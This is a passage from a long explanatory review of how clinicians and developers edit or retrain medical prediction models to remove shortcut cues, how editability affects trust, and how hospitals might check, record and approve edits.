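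The simplest way to remove a prototype is to set its weight to zero, which can cost accuracy. The alternative has been to retrain, which can take hours or days. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, cut this to seconds by keeping the prototypes and earlier layers fixed and changing only the final weights. As with additive models, the weights that fit almost as well as the best ones, w*, roughly fill an ellipsoid. When a user rejects prototype j, the program keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where wⱼ is zero. Under this approximation, removing the prototype raises the training error by at least

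(w*ⱼ)² / (2 [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

where the matrix H measures how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from w*. If the increase exceeds a set tolerance, the program reports that the user can't remove the prototype.

When another prototype responds to nearly the same images, [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is large and removing prototype j raises the loss only slightly, because the other prototype can replace it. The method is closer to refitting the last layer than to editing a single term, since it also changes the remaining weights. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the skin network had two ink prototypes and the dermatologist rejected one, much of its weight could therefore move to the other.

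Working without a dermatologist, Donnelly and colleagues tried to repair a neural network that classifies images from HAM10000, a public collection of skin images in seven diagnostic categories. They judged that ten of the network's 21 prototypes either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway.

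They present the warning as a safeguard against unreasonable requests. But the program evaluates a request by how well the remaining network fits the training data, and ink does predict cancer at the hospital with the purple pens. The more the network depends on ink, the more likely the program is to reject a request to remove it. The warning shows that a prototype is important to the network, but not whether it is medically sound.

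In a second test, 31 laypeople removed prototypes based on coloured squares that the researchers had added to bird photographs. They removed an average of 81 prototypes each. The computing took about two minutes per person, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier retraining method. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

Medical prototypes may be harder to read. For *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist compared 30 patches from test images with the prototypes the network had matched to them, and found 20 of the pairs clinically similar. Because the network can match patches to prototypes that a radiologist would consider different, deleting a prototype could affect patients whom nobody would expect from looking at its picture.

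Training can also fail altogether. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that a prototype network called PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 chest x-ray labels and had an accuracy of exactly zero for the other 12. For a rare finding, a model that always answered "no" would be right for most patients, so those zeros look more like a failure in training or testing than a fair measure of the method.

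### Training a network to ignore what an expert marks

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let the expert mark which inputs should not matter. A dermatologist would outline the ink in the training photographs, and the developer would train the network with an added penalty. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ A_d (∂s/∂x_d)²

Here, s is the network's score, x_d is the value of pixel d, and A_d is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The derivative measures how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. A larger λ penalizes the network more for using the marked area. This method refits the network instead of editing it. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes a related method that trains the network so that its heat maps concentrate on relevant regions.

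Outlining ink in thousands of photographs takes a lot of a dermatologist's time. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, need only a set of images with the unwanted cue and a set without it. The difference between the two sets' average activations gives a direction v, and the penalty discourages the score from changing along it:

prediction error + λ · average of (∇s · v)²

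They tested this on pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with x-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so a model could fit the labels by detecting either one. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of drain and disease. The researchers kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained a linear layer on its output. They then measured the model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

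The classifier scored 33.3% in the worst group after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on images with all four combinations in equal numbers. The penalty closed most of this gap, which amounts to about six patients in 25. Even 56% is barely better than tossing a coin, so the repaired classifier would still be of little use to patients in that group.

### Switching off internal features

A sparse autoencoder searches for nameable parts in a network that already exists. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock:

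z ≈ b + Σ aₖdₖ

Each dₖ is a fixed direction, and most of the amounts aₖ are zero for any one image. The expert looks at the images or texts in which a feature is most active and decides what it represents. If the feature represents ink, the expert switches it off by setting its aₖ to zero for every image.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models. They trace which features affect a classifier's output, and a person then switches off those irrelevant to the task. They report that this makes the classifier work better on new kinds of text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the example of a classifier that relies on a person's gender to decide whether a text describes a doctor or a nurse. The editor would switch off features that detect feminine pronouns.

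Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on the pneumothorax x-rays, with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, in place of the expert. They kept the 120 of 12,288 features that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung. The language model rated each one from 0 to 10 for how far it marked something other than evidence of the disease. Thirty-eight features scored 8 or more, including ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edge of the image. The researchers used these features to find directions to penalise, rather than switching them off, and then retrained the linear layer. For several forms of the penalty, accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

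The process used the drain labels in two ways, although the researchers call it autonomous. They found the directions using 600 images, with equal numbers from the four groups, and chose their settings by accuracy in the worst group of a validation set. Both steps require knowing which patients had a drain, so a hospital that had never noticed the drains could not carry them out.

### How a removed cue can survive

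A concept is named for what it mainly responds to, but it may respond to other things too. Suppose the ink and streak directions both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. If ink shifts a photograph's activations by 2 units along the ink direction, the ink score rises by 2 and the streak score by 0.6. With the earlier weights of 0.6 for ink and 0.5 for streaks, this adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 to the prediction. Deleting the ink weight reduces the effect to 0.3, but scaling up the other weights then increases it to 0.5. Ink therefore still raises the model's predictions, although the dermatologist no longer sees an ink concept in the model.

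Experts also can't delete a cue that isn't on the list of concepts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes that methods for disconnecting irrelevant concepts require someone to know those concepts in advance. Lists for medical images tend to contain medical findings. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) presents XpertXAI, a model whose concepts were chosen by an expert radiologist. According to *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), XpertXAI finds those concepts by searching radiology reports for phrases defined by radiologists. A report on a patient's lungs is unlikely to mention a cue such as the lettering in the corner of the film.

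A short list of concepts can also lower accuracy. The skin model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built with eight concepts had an AUC of 0.947 on HAM10000, close to the original network's 0.963. On a second collection of skin images, its AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.821 for the original, although they describe this too as matching the original. They offer a hybrid that adds a second predictor with access to all the activations. The hybrid recovers most of the loss, with AUCs of 0.962 and 0.801, but nobody can interpret the second predictor, and it can keep using a cue that the expert has deleted. On the everyday photographs, deleting and rescaling raised the hybrid's accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%, a smaller gain than for the model without the second predictor.

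Sparse autoencoders also miss some of what a network encodes. The best one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reproduced about 94% of the variation in a medical image network's activations. The other 6% could contain a cue that experts can't switch off because no feature represents it.

After people remove a concept from a model, retraining can lead the model to use the same cue through a different concept. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used bird photographs in which landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds mostly on water. The original model's top concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After people removed background concepts and the researchers retrained the model on the same photographs, "water" became the top concept for waterbirds and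 "bamboo" became important for landbirds.

Their own method, CBDebug, retrains on reweighted images instead. Each image with unwanted concept scores v and label y gets a weight of about

P(v) · P(y) / P(v, y)

Suppose that 45 of 50 malignant lesions and 5 of 50 benign ones have ink beside them. Giving each inked malignant lesion a weight of 0.56 and each inked benign one a weight of 5 makes both groups count as 25 lesions. Once the uninked lesions are balanced the same way, ink no longer predicts cancer. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concept into some of the training images. If no benign lesion had ink, reweighting could not help, because there would be no inked benign lesions to weight. Likewise, if doctors admitted every asthmatic patient, no weighting could recover the risk those patients would have faced at home.

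| Post-hoc concept model | Birds, accuracy in worst group | Skin lesions, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 0.393 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 0.417 |
| Removed, then retrained on the same images | 33.2% | 0.377 |
| Removed, then retrained with CBDebug | 51.9% | 0.580 |

Six people chose which concepts to remove from the bird model, and a language model chose them for the skin lesion model. The original skin model did worse than guessing, presumably because the shortcuts it had learned led to wrong answers on the test images. CBDebug made it slightly better than guessing, though results varied widely between runs. Removal alone made the bird model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model had so few concepts, and relied so heavily on the background, that little useful was left after the removal.

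The direction that represents a cue in the network can also change during training. Fel and colleagues trained a whole network on similar bird photographs while penalising the direction that originally represented the background. The network came to represent the background in a different direction, which the penalty did not affect. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept the penalty on the background, and accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

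Another test used LEACE, an existing method that erases a concept from one layer so that a linear detector can't find it. At that layer, the AUCs of linear detectors for the background fell to 0.44 and 0.59. But a more flexible detector still recognised the background with an AUC above 0.98, and the linear detectors worked again two layers later. A team that checked only the edited layer with a linear detector would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

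### Does fixing a known fault reveal unknown ones?

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the fault in advance because they had planted it or had picked a dataset known for it, so they could measure accuracy on the cases where the cue misleads. The dermatologist who stops the skin network from relying on ink has no such measurement for rulers or dark corners. Those cues might gain influence, since retraining without ink can shift the network's reliance to the next best predictors of the label. The team that rejected the pneumonia network in the 1990s also worried about faults it had not found.

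The experts also see a much smaller share of a network than of an additive model. In Münster, three people read all 85 terms of their model in four hours. Fel and colleagues' language model rated about 1% of the autoencoder's features, chosen for how well they separated the two classes. Those features would rarely include a cue that matters for only a few patients.

Some tests can find a fault that nobody has named. If a network can still distinguish malignant from benign lesions when the lesion is covered, it must be using something else in the photograph. *Mask of Truth* examines how sensitive classifiers are to unexpected regions of medical images. *RoentMod* uses an image generator to add one disease to a normal chest x-ray, then checks whether a network's predictions for other diseases change. Those predictions often rose in existing networks, which may mean that the networks rely on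 a shortcut. The penalty developed by Ross and colleagues can also be used without an expert's marks, to train several networks that separate the classes in different ways. An expert could then compare the networks and choose the one that relies on the most sensible features.

Each test misses different problems. Covering the lesion would reveal a network's reliance on the purple ink beside it, but not on the hairs growing across it.

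## Does being able to edit a model make people trust it?

One data scientist who tried GAM Changer told Wang and colleagues that editing "will please a lot of stakeholders, and increases trust and acceptance". This could mean that people are more willing to use a model they can change, that they become better at judging when to rely on it, or that patients do better. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a doctor who helped edit the pneumonia model might consult it more often and still follow it when it wrongly rates a patient as low risk, in which case more trust would do harm.

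### People use forecasts more when they can adjust them

The best-known evidence on people's willingness to use a model comes from a non-medical task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

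| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Moving a forecast by two percentiles can barely correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, yet almost as many people were willing to use the model with this option as with larger adjustments. People seem to want some control but to care little about how much they get. If clinicians respond in the same way, their willingness to use a model they can edit is weak evidence that the edits fix anything.

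People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, but only because more of them used it. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely, and 24.5 for those who ignored it. People chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse.

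The third experiment also provides some evidence that control improves people's opinion of a model. Of the people who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts. The first group also rated the model's accuracy more highly relative to their own. The higher rating was justified in this task because the model was more accurate than most people. If control also raises people's opinion of a model with a dangerous fault, they will be less likely to overrule it.

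The effect may not be specific to models. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts by about as much, from 21% to 41%.

In all these experiments, participants adjusted forecasts for one student at a time. They neither saw nor changed any relationship the model had learned. Similarly, a doctor who overrules the score of one asthmatic patient leaves the model's asthma term unchanged for the next patient.

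### Does changing the model itself have the same effect?

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, came closer to testing an edit. They asked 157 students at a German university to forecast a share price in ten rounds. Before starting, each student chose between using their own forecasts and an algorithm's.

When students had no influence over the algorithm, 44% chose it. Among those who could change each of its forecasts by up to €5, 69% chose it. A third group could instead change the algorithm's design, by choosing one of four settings for how heavily it weighted market sentiment, and 58% of that group chose it.

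Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that influence over the forecasts works better than influence over the design. The evidence is weak because the two groups differed by only five people (36 of 52 compared with 31 of 53). The rise from 44% to 58% could also be chance, so the experiment does not establish whether changing a model's design makes people more willing to use it. The students also had no reason to think that any of the four settings was faulty, whereas a clinician edits a model to remove something that looks dangerous.

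*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment with an additive model. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and about half of them saw the model's curves. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. As in the original experiment, people were more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its predictions, here by up to 50 bicycles. Seeing the curves had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Only 180 of the participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the curves.

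Neither experiment tested what happens when people can both see a model's learned curves and change them, as they can in GAM Changer. The German students could change an algorithm's design but saw no learned curves, and Bohlen and colleagues' participants saw curves they couldn't change.

In these experiments, the people who had control were also the ones who used the forecasts. In a hospital, a small team would edit the model and many other people would use it. Those other users would gain no control from the team's edits, so any increase in willingness to use the model might be limited to the editors.

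### What seven data scientists thought of GAM Changer

Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists, none of them clinicians, edit curves. They recruited the participants by advertising on the InterpretML library's online issue board. All seven had built additive models at work. Four worked in finance, two in health care and one in media.

Each participant joined a video call of about an hour and received $25. After an eight-minute tutorial, they used GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether a loan applicant would repay. The researchers chose lending because people can understand it without specialist knowledge. They suggested edits to five features but encouraged participants to edit the model as they saw fit.

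On a seven-point scale, the tool scored an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding. All seven participants gave top marks to the tool for enjoyment and to the commands for deleting an effect and for forcing a curve to rise or fall.

Every participant had seen models learn odd patterns at work, and most already had ways of fixing them. One removed features after discussing the curves with domain experts. At another's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which features it could use. A third trained several models with different settings and looked for one that was accurate and had the expected trends. A fourth had written software that automatically smoothed curves, forced them to rise or fall, and deleted the effects of missing values. Two of the participants in finance had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain their decisions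 to applicants. Some of these methods involve retraining, which can move an unwanted effect to a proxy, so editing the model directly might have been an improvement.

Some participants had doubts about editing by hand. One thought retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more "objective". Another worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". That participant still thought the tool was useful for fixing obvious errors, and liked the edit history as a record for auditors.

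The participants disagreed most clearly about the debt-to-income ratio, which compares an applicant's debts with their income. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, and fell between 8% and 40%. One of the suggested tasks was to raise the scores at the low end. Five of the seven thought the low scores there made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. They disagreed about what to do next:

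- One raised the scores anyway, arguing that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience.
- Another made the same edit because a lender should not penalise people for having no debt.
- A third was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first.
- A fourth kept the overall shape and smoothed out small bumps, which looked like accidents of the sample.

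The argument about open accounts is only partly right, because the edit would make the accounts feature reflect inexperience no more than it already did. The argument about penalising people with no debt is a judgement about fairness, which repayment data could not settle.

Seven participants are enough to show that experienced users can learn the tool quickly and can disagree about a single curve, but too few to show how common either result is. Even if a third of all users disliked the tool, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 6% of the time. This sample wasn't random. Participants had answered an advertisement on a library's issue board, so they probably already liked the kind of model the library produces. The tool's developers ran the sessions, which may have encouraged generous ratings, and participants had no rival tool for comparison. The ratings also cover only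 the software, so they don't show that anyone trusted the edited lending model more or that the edits improved it.

### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

Better judgement means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of the apartment's features. The model used either two features or eight.

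One apartment was chosen because the model would get it wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. Seeing the two-feature formula helped people work out what the model would predict, but it did not lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its predictions.

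People's reported trust also differed from their behavior. In the first experiment, participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but their own estimates were no closer to its predictions. A hospital that measured trust only with a questionnaire could therefore misjudge how its doctors use a model.

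Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy reading the formula to notice how strange the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistake as well as the others did. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the formula again made people do worse if they got no warning, but it made no significant difference if they did. A hospital could try both measures by asking doctors for their own estimate first and flagging patients unlike those in the training data.

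These participants were laypeople paid a few dollars to price apartments, and clinicians might examine a formula more critically. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study of clinicians that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest x-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

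The clinicians saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the x-ray that had most influenced the prediction. For the model biased by age, the heat map highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, instead of the lungs.

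Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points of accuracy, but the 95% interval runs from a worsening of 2.7 points to an improvement of 7.2. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been less accurate than they were with no model.

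A heat map over the ribs and spine shows which areas a model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out that the model is using them as signs of the patient's age. Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, which was not a significant further gain.

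### Reading a model before release and at the bedside

Inspecting an additive model may still be useful despite these results, because an inspection team has a different task from a doctor treating a patient. Suppose an additive model had learned that the risk of pneumonia jumps at age 80. A team that saw the whole age curve could notice the jump, check how many patients were on either side of it, and smooth it for everyone. A doctor with an 82-year-old patient would see only that age had raised this patient's score, which sounds reasonable. The doctor would also have less time, and could overrule the prediction only for that patient.

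In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula to find apartments it would misprice. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder to discover in a black box. But when participants were shown the same formula, it distracted them from noticing how strange one of the apartments was. This is a good reason to inspect a model before release, but not to show its formula to every user.

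Inspecting a model before release has its own weaknesses. The Münster team, for example, tended to trust curves it couldn't understand. None of these experiments tested whether editing a model makes people better at judging it. Editing might teach clinicians where a model is weak, or it might make them overconfident in a model they believe they have fixed.

Many users may never look at the curves. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana describes a team cleaning up a model before putting it into use. He says many users then want only a red, yellow or green signal, and would look for an explanation only if the model strongly disagreed with what they were about to do. Those users would miss errors that agreed with their plans. A doctor who planned to admit an asthmatic patient might question a mistaken green signal, but one already inclined to send the patient home would take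 it as confirmation and have no reason to look further.

Caruana also says he knows clinicians who now refuse to use models they can't interpret. This is anecdotal evidence about which models clinicians are willing to use, and it doesn't show that those clinicians make better decisions with the models they accept.

### Do patients do better?

None of the studies described here let clinicians correct what a model had learned and then measured what happened to patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians proposed treatment plans with the help of an AI system, but they did not edit the system, and the patient was an actor in a video. The closest evidence on real patients concerns the kidney equation. Black patients gained access to transplants after a national policy removed race from the equation and restored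 lost waiting time. This evidence concerns one particular change to a formula and does not show whether letting clinicians edit models helps patients.

A trial would have to compare patients treated with the edited model, the original model and no model. It would need about 15,000 patients in each group, more than in the whole pneumonia dataset, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 11% to 10%. Most edits would probably have a much smaller effect on the overall death rate, because they change few predictions.

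A study would need far fewer people if it enrolled only patients whose care an edit would change, but testing the asthma edit this way would again mean sending some high-risk patients home.

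## How should an edit be checked, recorded and approved?

Hospitals will rarely have a trial showing whether an edit helps patients, so they have to approve edits on weaker evidence. The usual test, performance on held-out records, can be misleading because those records share the distortions of the training data. For the same reason, the accuracy lost on the Christchurch data could not show whether those edits were right.

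### A good edit that lowers the score and a bad one that raises it

Suppose a hospital has held-out records of 5,000 pneumonia patients, 500 of them with asthma, and plans to admit everyone whose predicted risk of death is 10% or more. The numbers in this example are invented.

One editor raises asthma's contribution from −0.30 to +0.03, the value for patients without asthma. This multiplies an asthmatic patient's predicted odds of death by 1.39, so asthmatic patients whose original predicted risk was between 7.4% and 10% now reach the 10% cut-off. Seven of these 80 patients died.

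Another editor assumes that a peak in the blood pressure curve at very low readings is noise and replaces it with a straight line. The edit lowers the predicted risk for twenty patients from 15% to 9%, but three of them died, which matches the original 15%.

| | Asthma edit | Blood pressure edit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cross the cut-off | 80, from home to hospital | 20, from hospital to home |
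| Recorded deaths among them | 7 | 3 |
| Predictions that become right | 7 | 17 |
| Predictions that become wrong | 73 | 3 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +0.3 points |

A prediction is counted as accurate if a patient who died had a predicted risk above the cut-off, or a survivor had one below it. Most patients survive, so almost any edit that lowers predicted risk near the cut-off will look like an improvement. The blood pressure edit raises accuracy even though it would send home 20 patients with a well-known danger sign.

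The 73 new "errors" from the asthma edit are patients who survived with hospital care. If 20% of the 80 patients would have died at home, as in the earlier example, discharging them would have led to 16 deaths instead of seven.

The team should therefore count the patients who cross the cut-off, in each direction, before it looks at accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that in health care an edit has a substantial impact if it changes a deployed model's prediction for even one patient. The count can also show that an edit does too little. If 380 of the 500 asthmatic patients were below the 10% cut-off before the edit and 300 are still below it afterwards, the hospital would still send those 300 home.

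The count depends on the cut-off, so a team that expects the cut-off to change should repeat the count at several values. The count shows whose care might change, but not whether the change is good for them.

### Checks before anyone uses the edited model

The easiest check is to run the original and edited models on the same records and compare every score. In an additive model, patients outside the edited part of the curve should have exactly the same score as before. If any of their scores differ, someone changed the wrong bin or the baseline.

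*Calibration by subgroup* compares predicted and recorded deaths among groups such as women, patients over 80, or patients with asthma. It can show that an edit accidentally raised or lowered the predicted risk for a large group. For the patients the edit was meant to affect, the team should write down the expected mismatch before running the test. Among the 80 patients above, the original model predicts about seven deaths and the edited one about nine, so the edited model should overestimate the recorded deaths. But seven deaths among 80 patients are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 17%, which includes both predictions. A much larger sample would narrow that range but would still measure only the risk under past care.

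In *case review*, clinicians who did not make the edit read the notes of patients who crossed the cut-off. The reviewers should not see the predictions or the outcomes, because knowing that a patient survived makes it easier to believe the patient could have gone home. The team should mix in some patients who did not cross, so that reviewers can't guess what the edit did. In the example, reviewers would probably object to discharging the 20 patients with very low blood pressure. Reviewers might still miss an error that most doctors share.

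Reading notes can also reveal faults in the data. Hegselmann and colleagues labelled 891 stays as followed by readmission or death, and checked 20 of them against further clinical information. A sample of 20 catches only common errors. If reviewers find no problem in 20 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

*Data from another hospital or period* can show whether an edit removed a local quirk, such as the old clotting test in Münster. The team has to test the edited model as it stands, because retraining it on the new records, as the Münster team did in Boston, replaces the edited curves. But another hospital may not record the same things. One of the 41 variables in the final Münster model could not be reconstructed from the Boston database. A second hospital also doesn't help with a pattern caused by care that is the same everywhere. The asthma pattern, for example,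 appeared in pneumonia records from 78 hospitals. The most useful test site would be one that treats asthmatic patients differently.

An edited model can sometimes predict later data better than the original. One data scientist interviewed by Wang and colleagues forced curves to rise or fall and removed small bumps because this had made models more accurate in use. This is one person's report, and it concerns chance patterns in the sample, where new data can show that the edit was right.

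*Silent running* means that the hospital's live system calculates predictions for new patients without showing them to anyone. It reveals missing inputs, changed codes and the number of alerts staff would receive. Running the original and edited versions side by side also produces a list of new patients on whom they disagree, though this can be slow. If a hospital sees 40 pneumonia patients a week and the asthma edit affects 1.6% of them, as in the example, three months of silent running will produce about eight patients for the list. Because nobody's care changes, silent running doesn't show how doctors would respond to the predictions or what would happen to asthmatic patients at home.

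Only a *prospective trial* can measure the combined effect of the model and the doctors' response to it. Testing a single edit this way would usually take too many patients, so a hospital is more likely to compare care with the whole edited model to care without it. A good result would support using that model but would not show that each edit was right, because a bad edit affecting 20 patients in 5,000 could easily go unnoticed.

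### What to write down

GAM Changer's edit history has no separate place for evidence or a reviewer. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues typed their own name at the end of each edit's description, following their company's practice for code.

A fuller record of the asthma edit might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit. Not for forecasting deaths |
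| Original curve | Asthma −0.30, no asthma +0.03, with error bars and patient numbers |
| Change | Asthma to +0.03. No interaction term includes asthma |
| Reason | Intensive treatment probably explains the lower death rate |
| Evidence | Share of patients with and without asthma who went to intensive care. No data on risk at home |
| Expected effect | 80 of 5,000 test patients move from home to hospital. Accuracy falls |
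| Editor | Name, post, date |
| Reviewer | A lung specialist who took no part in the edit, with the results of the case review |
| Way back | Restore version 1.0 if silent running shows changes in patients without asthma |

The evidence entry should state what is unknown, because a later reader could otherwise mistake +0.03 for a measured effect. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse the edit. A hospital could also split approval into two steps, one for silent running and another for use with patients.

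The record should include curves the team questioned but decided to keep. Hegselmann and colleagues recorded the problems they found for every term, so a later team can reconsider the 15 terms the original team kept despite a problem.

Without a record, edits can also be lost. Refitting the model on newer data replaces every curve, and asthma may again appear to lower the risk. The team then has to look at the new curve and decide again whether and how to edit it, since the old correction may no longer be the right size.

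### When the experts disagree

Doctors can disagree widely about which curves to keep, as they did in Münster, so a hospital should decide before the first inspection how it will handle disagreement. Each clinician can write down a judgement before the group talks, so that junior members don't just adopt the most senior member's view.

When clinicians disagree about an edit, the next step depends on what they disagree about. If they read the graph differently, they can look at it again together. If they differ over why asthma lowers the predicted risk, treatment records may help. If they differ over whether a missed case is worse than an unnecessary admission, patient data won't settle it. The dispute among data scientists over borrowers with little debt was partly of this kind. Whoever is accountable for the hospital's admission policy should decide which error is worse, and patients should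 have a say. Wang and colleagues planned to develop editing guidelines with experts and people affected by edited models.

It often helps to discuss patients instead of curves. Suppose one doctor wants to set asthma at +0.03 and another at +0.30. The higher value would also move patients whose risk the original model put between 5.7% and 7.4% above the cut-off. If there are 60 such patients, the doctors can read some of their notes. If there are none, the disagreement doesn't affect any decision at this cut-off.

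Averaging the two opinions can give a result that nobody supports. If one doctor believes asthma really does protect patients and would leave its value at −0.30, while another would set it to +0.30, the average is zero.

The group also needs a rule for cases where it can't agree. Here, keeping the learned curve would send asthmatic patients home, even though it may look like the neutral choice. It might be safer to withhold the model's prediction for these patients and let the doctor decide.

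### How an editor's bias enters the model

An edit replaces something learned from thousands of patients with one person's judgement, which may be prejudiced. Suppose a model has learned that chest pain raises the risk more in women than in men. A doctor who believes that women exaggerate pain might remove the difference and record it as noise, an explanation that would sound reasonable in the edit history. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users won't introduce harmful bias, overfit the model or deliberately manipulate it, and call for research on how to audit and regulate editing.

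Bias can also prevent an edit. Inspectors look for curves that surprise them, so a curve that reproduces unequal care may seem normal to doctors who have seen that inequality throughout their careers. Incentives can affect approval too, since a hospital that is short of beds may find it easier to accept an edit that lowers predicted risks.

A reviewer can ask the editor what evidence would have justified the opposite edit. If a curve differs between men and women, the reviewer can first judge it without knowing which sex is which. A dozen edits can each look harmless but together lower the predicted risk of one group, so the team should also compare the original model with the final one and count how many people in each sex, age and ethnic group crossed the cut-off.

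### American rules on decision software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Whether it has a say over an edit therefore depends first on whether the model is a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains four legal conditions that software for clinicians must meet to fall outside the definition:

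- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment or laboratory instruments.
- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, or with sources such as guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

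FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, so a version of the children's sepsis model that raised alarms would be a device. The Münster readmission model would probably be one too if a company sold it in the United States, because it used trends in measurements taken repeatedly over hours, and FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern.

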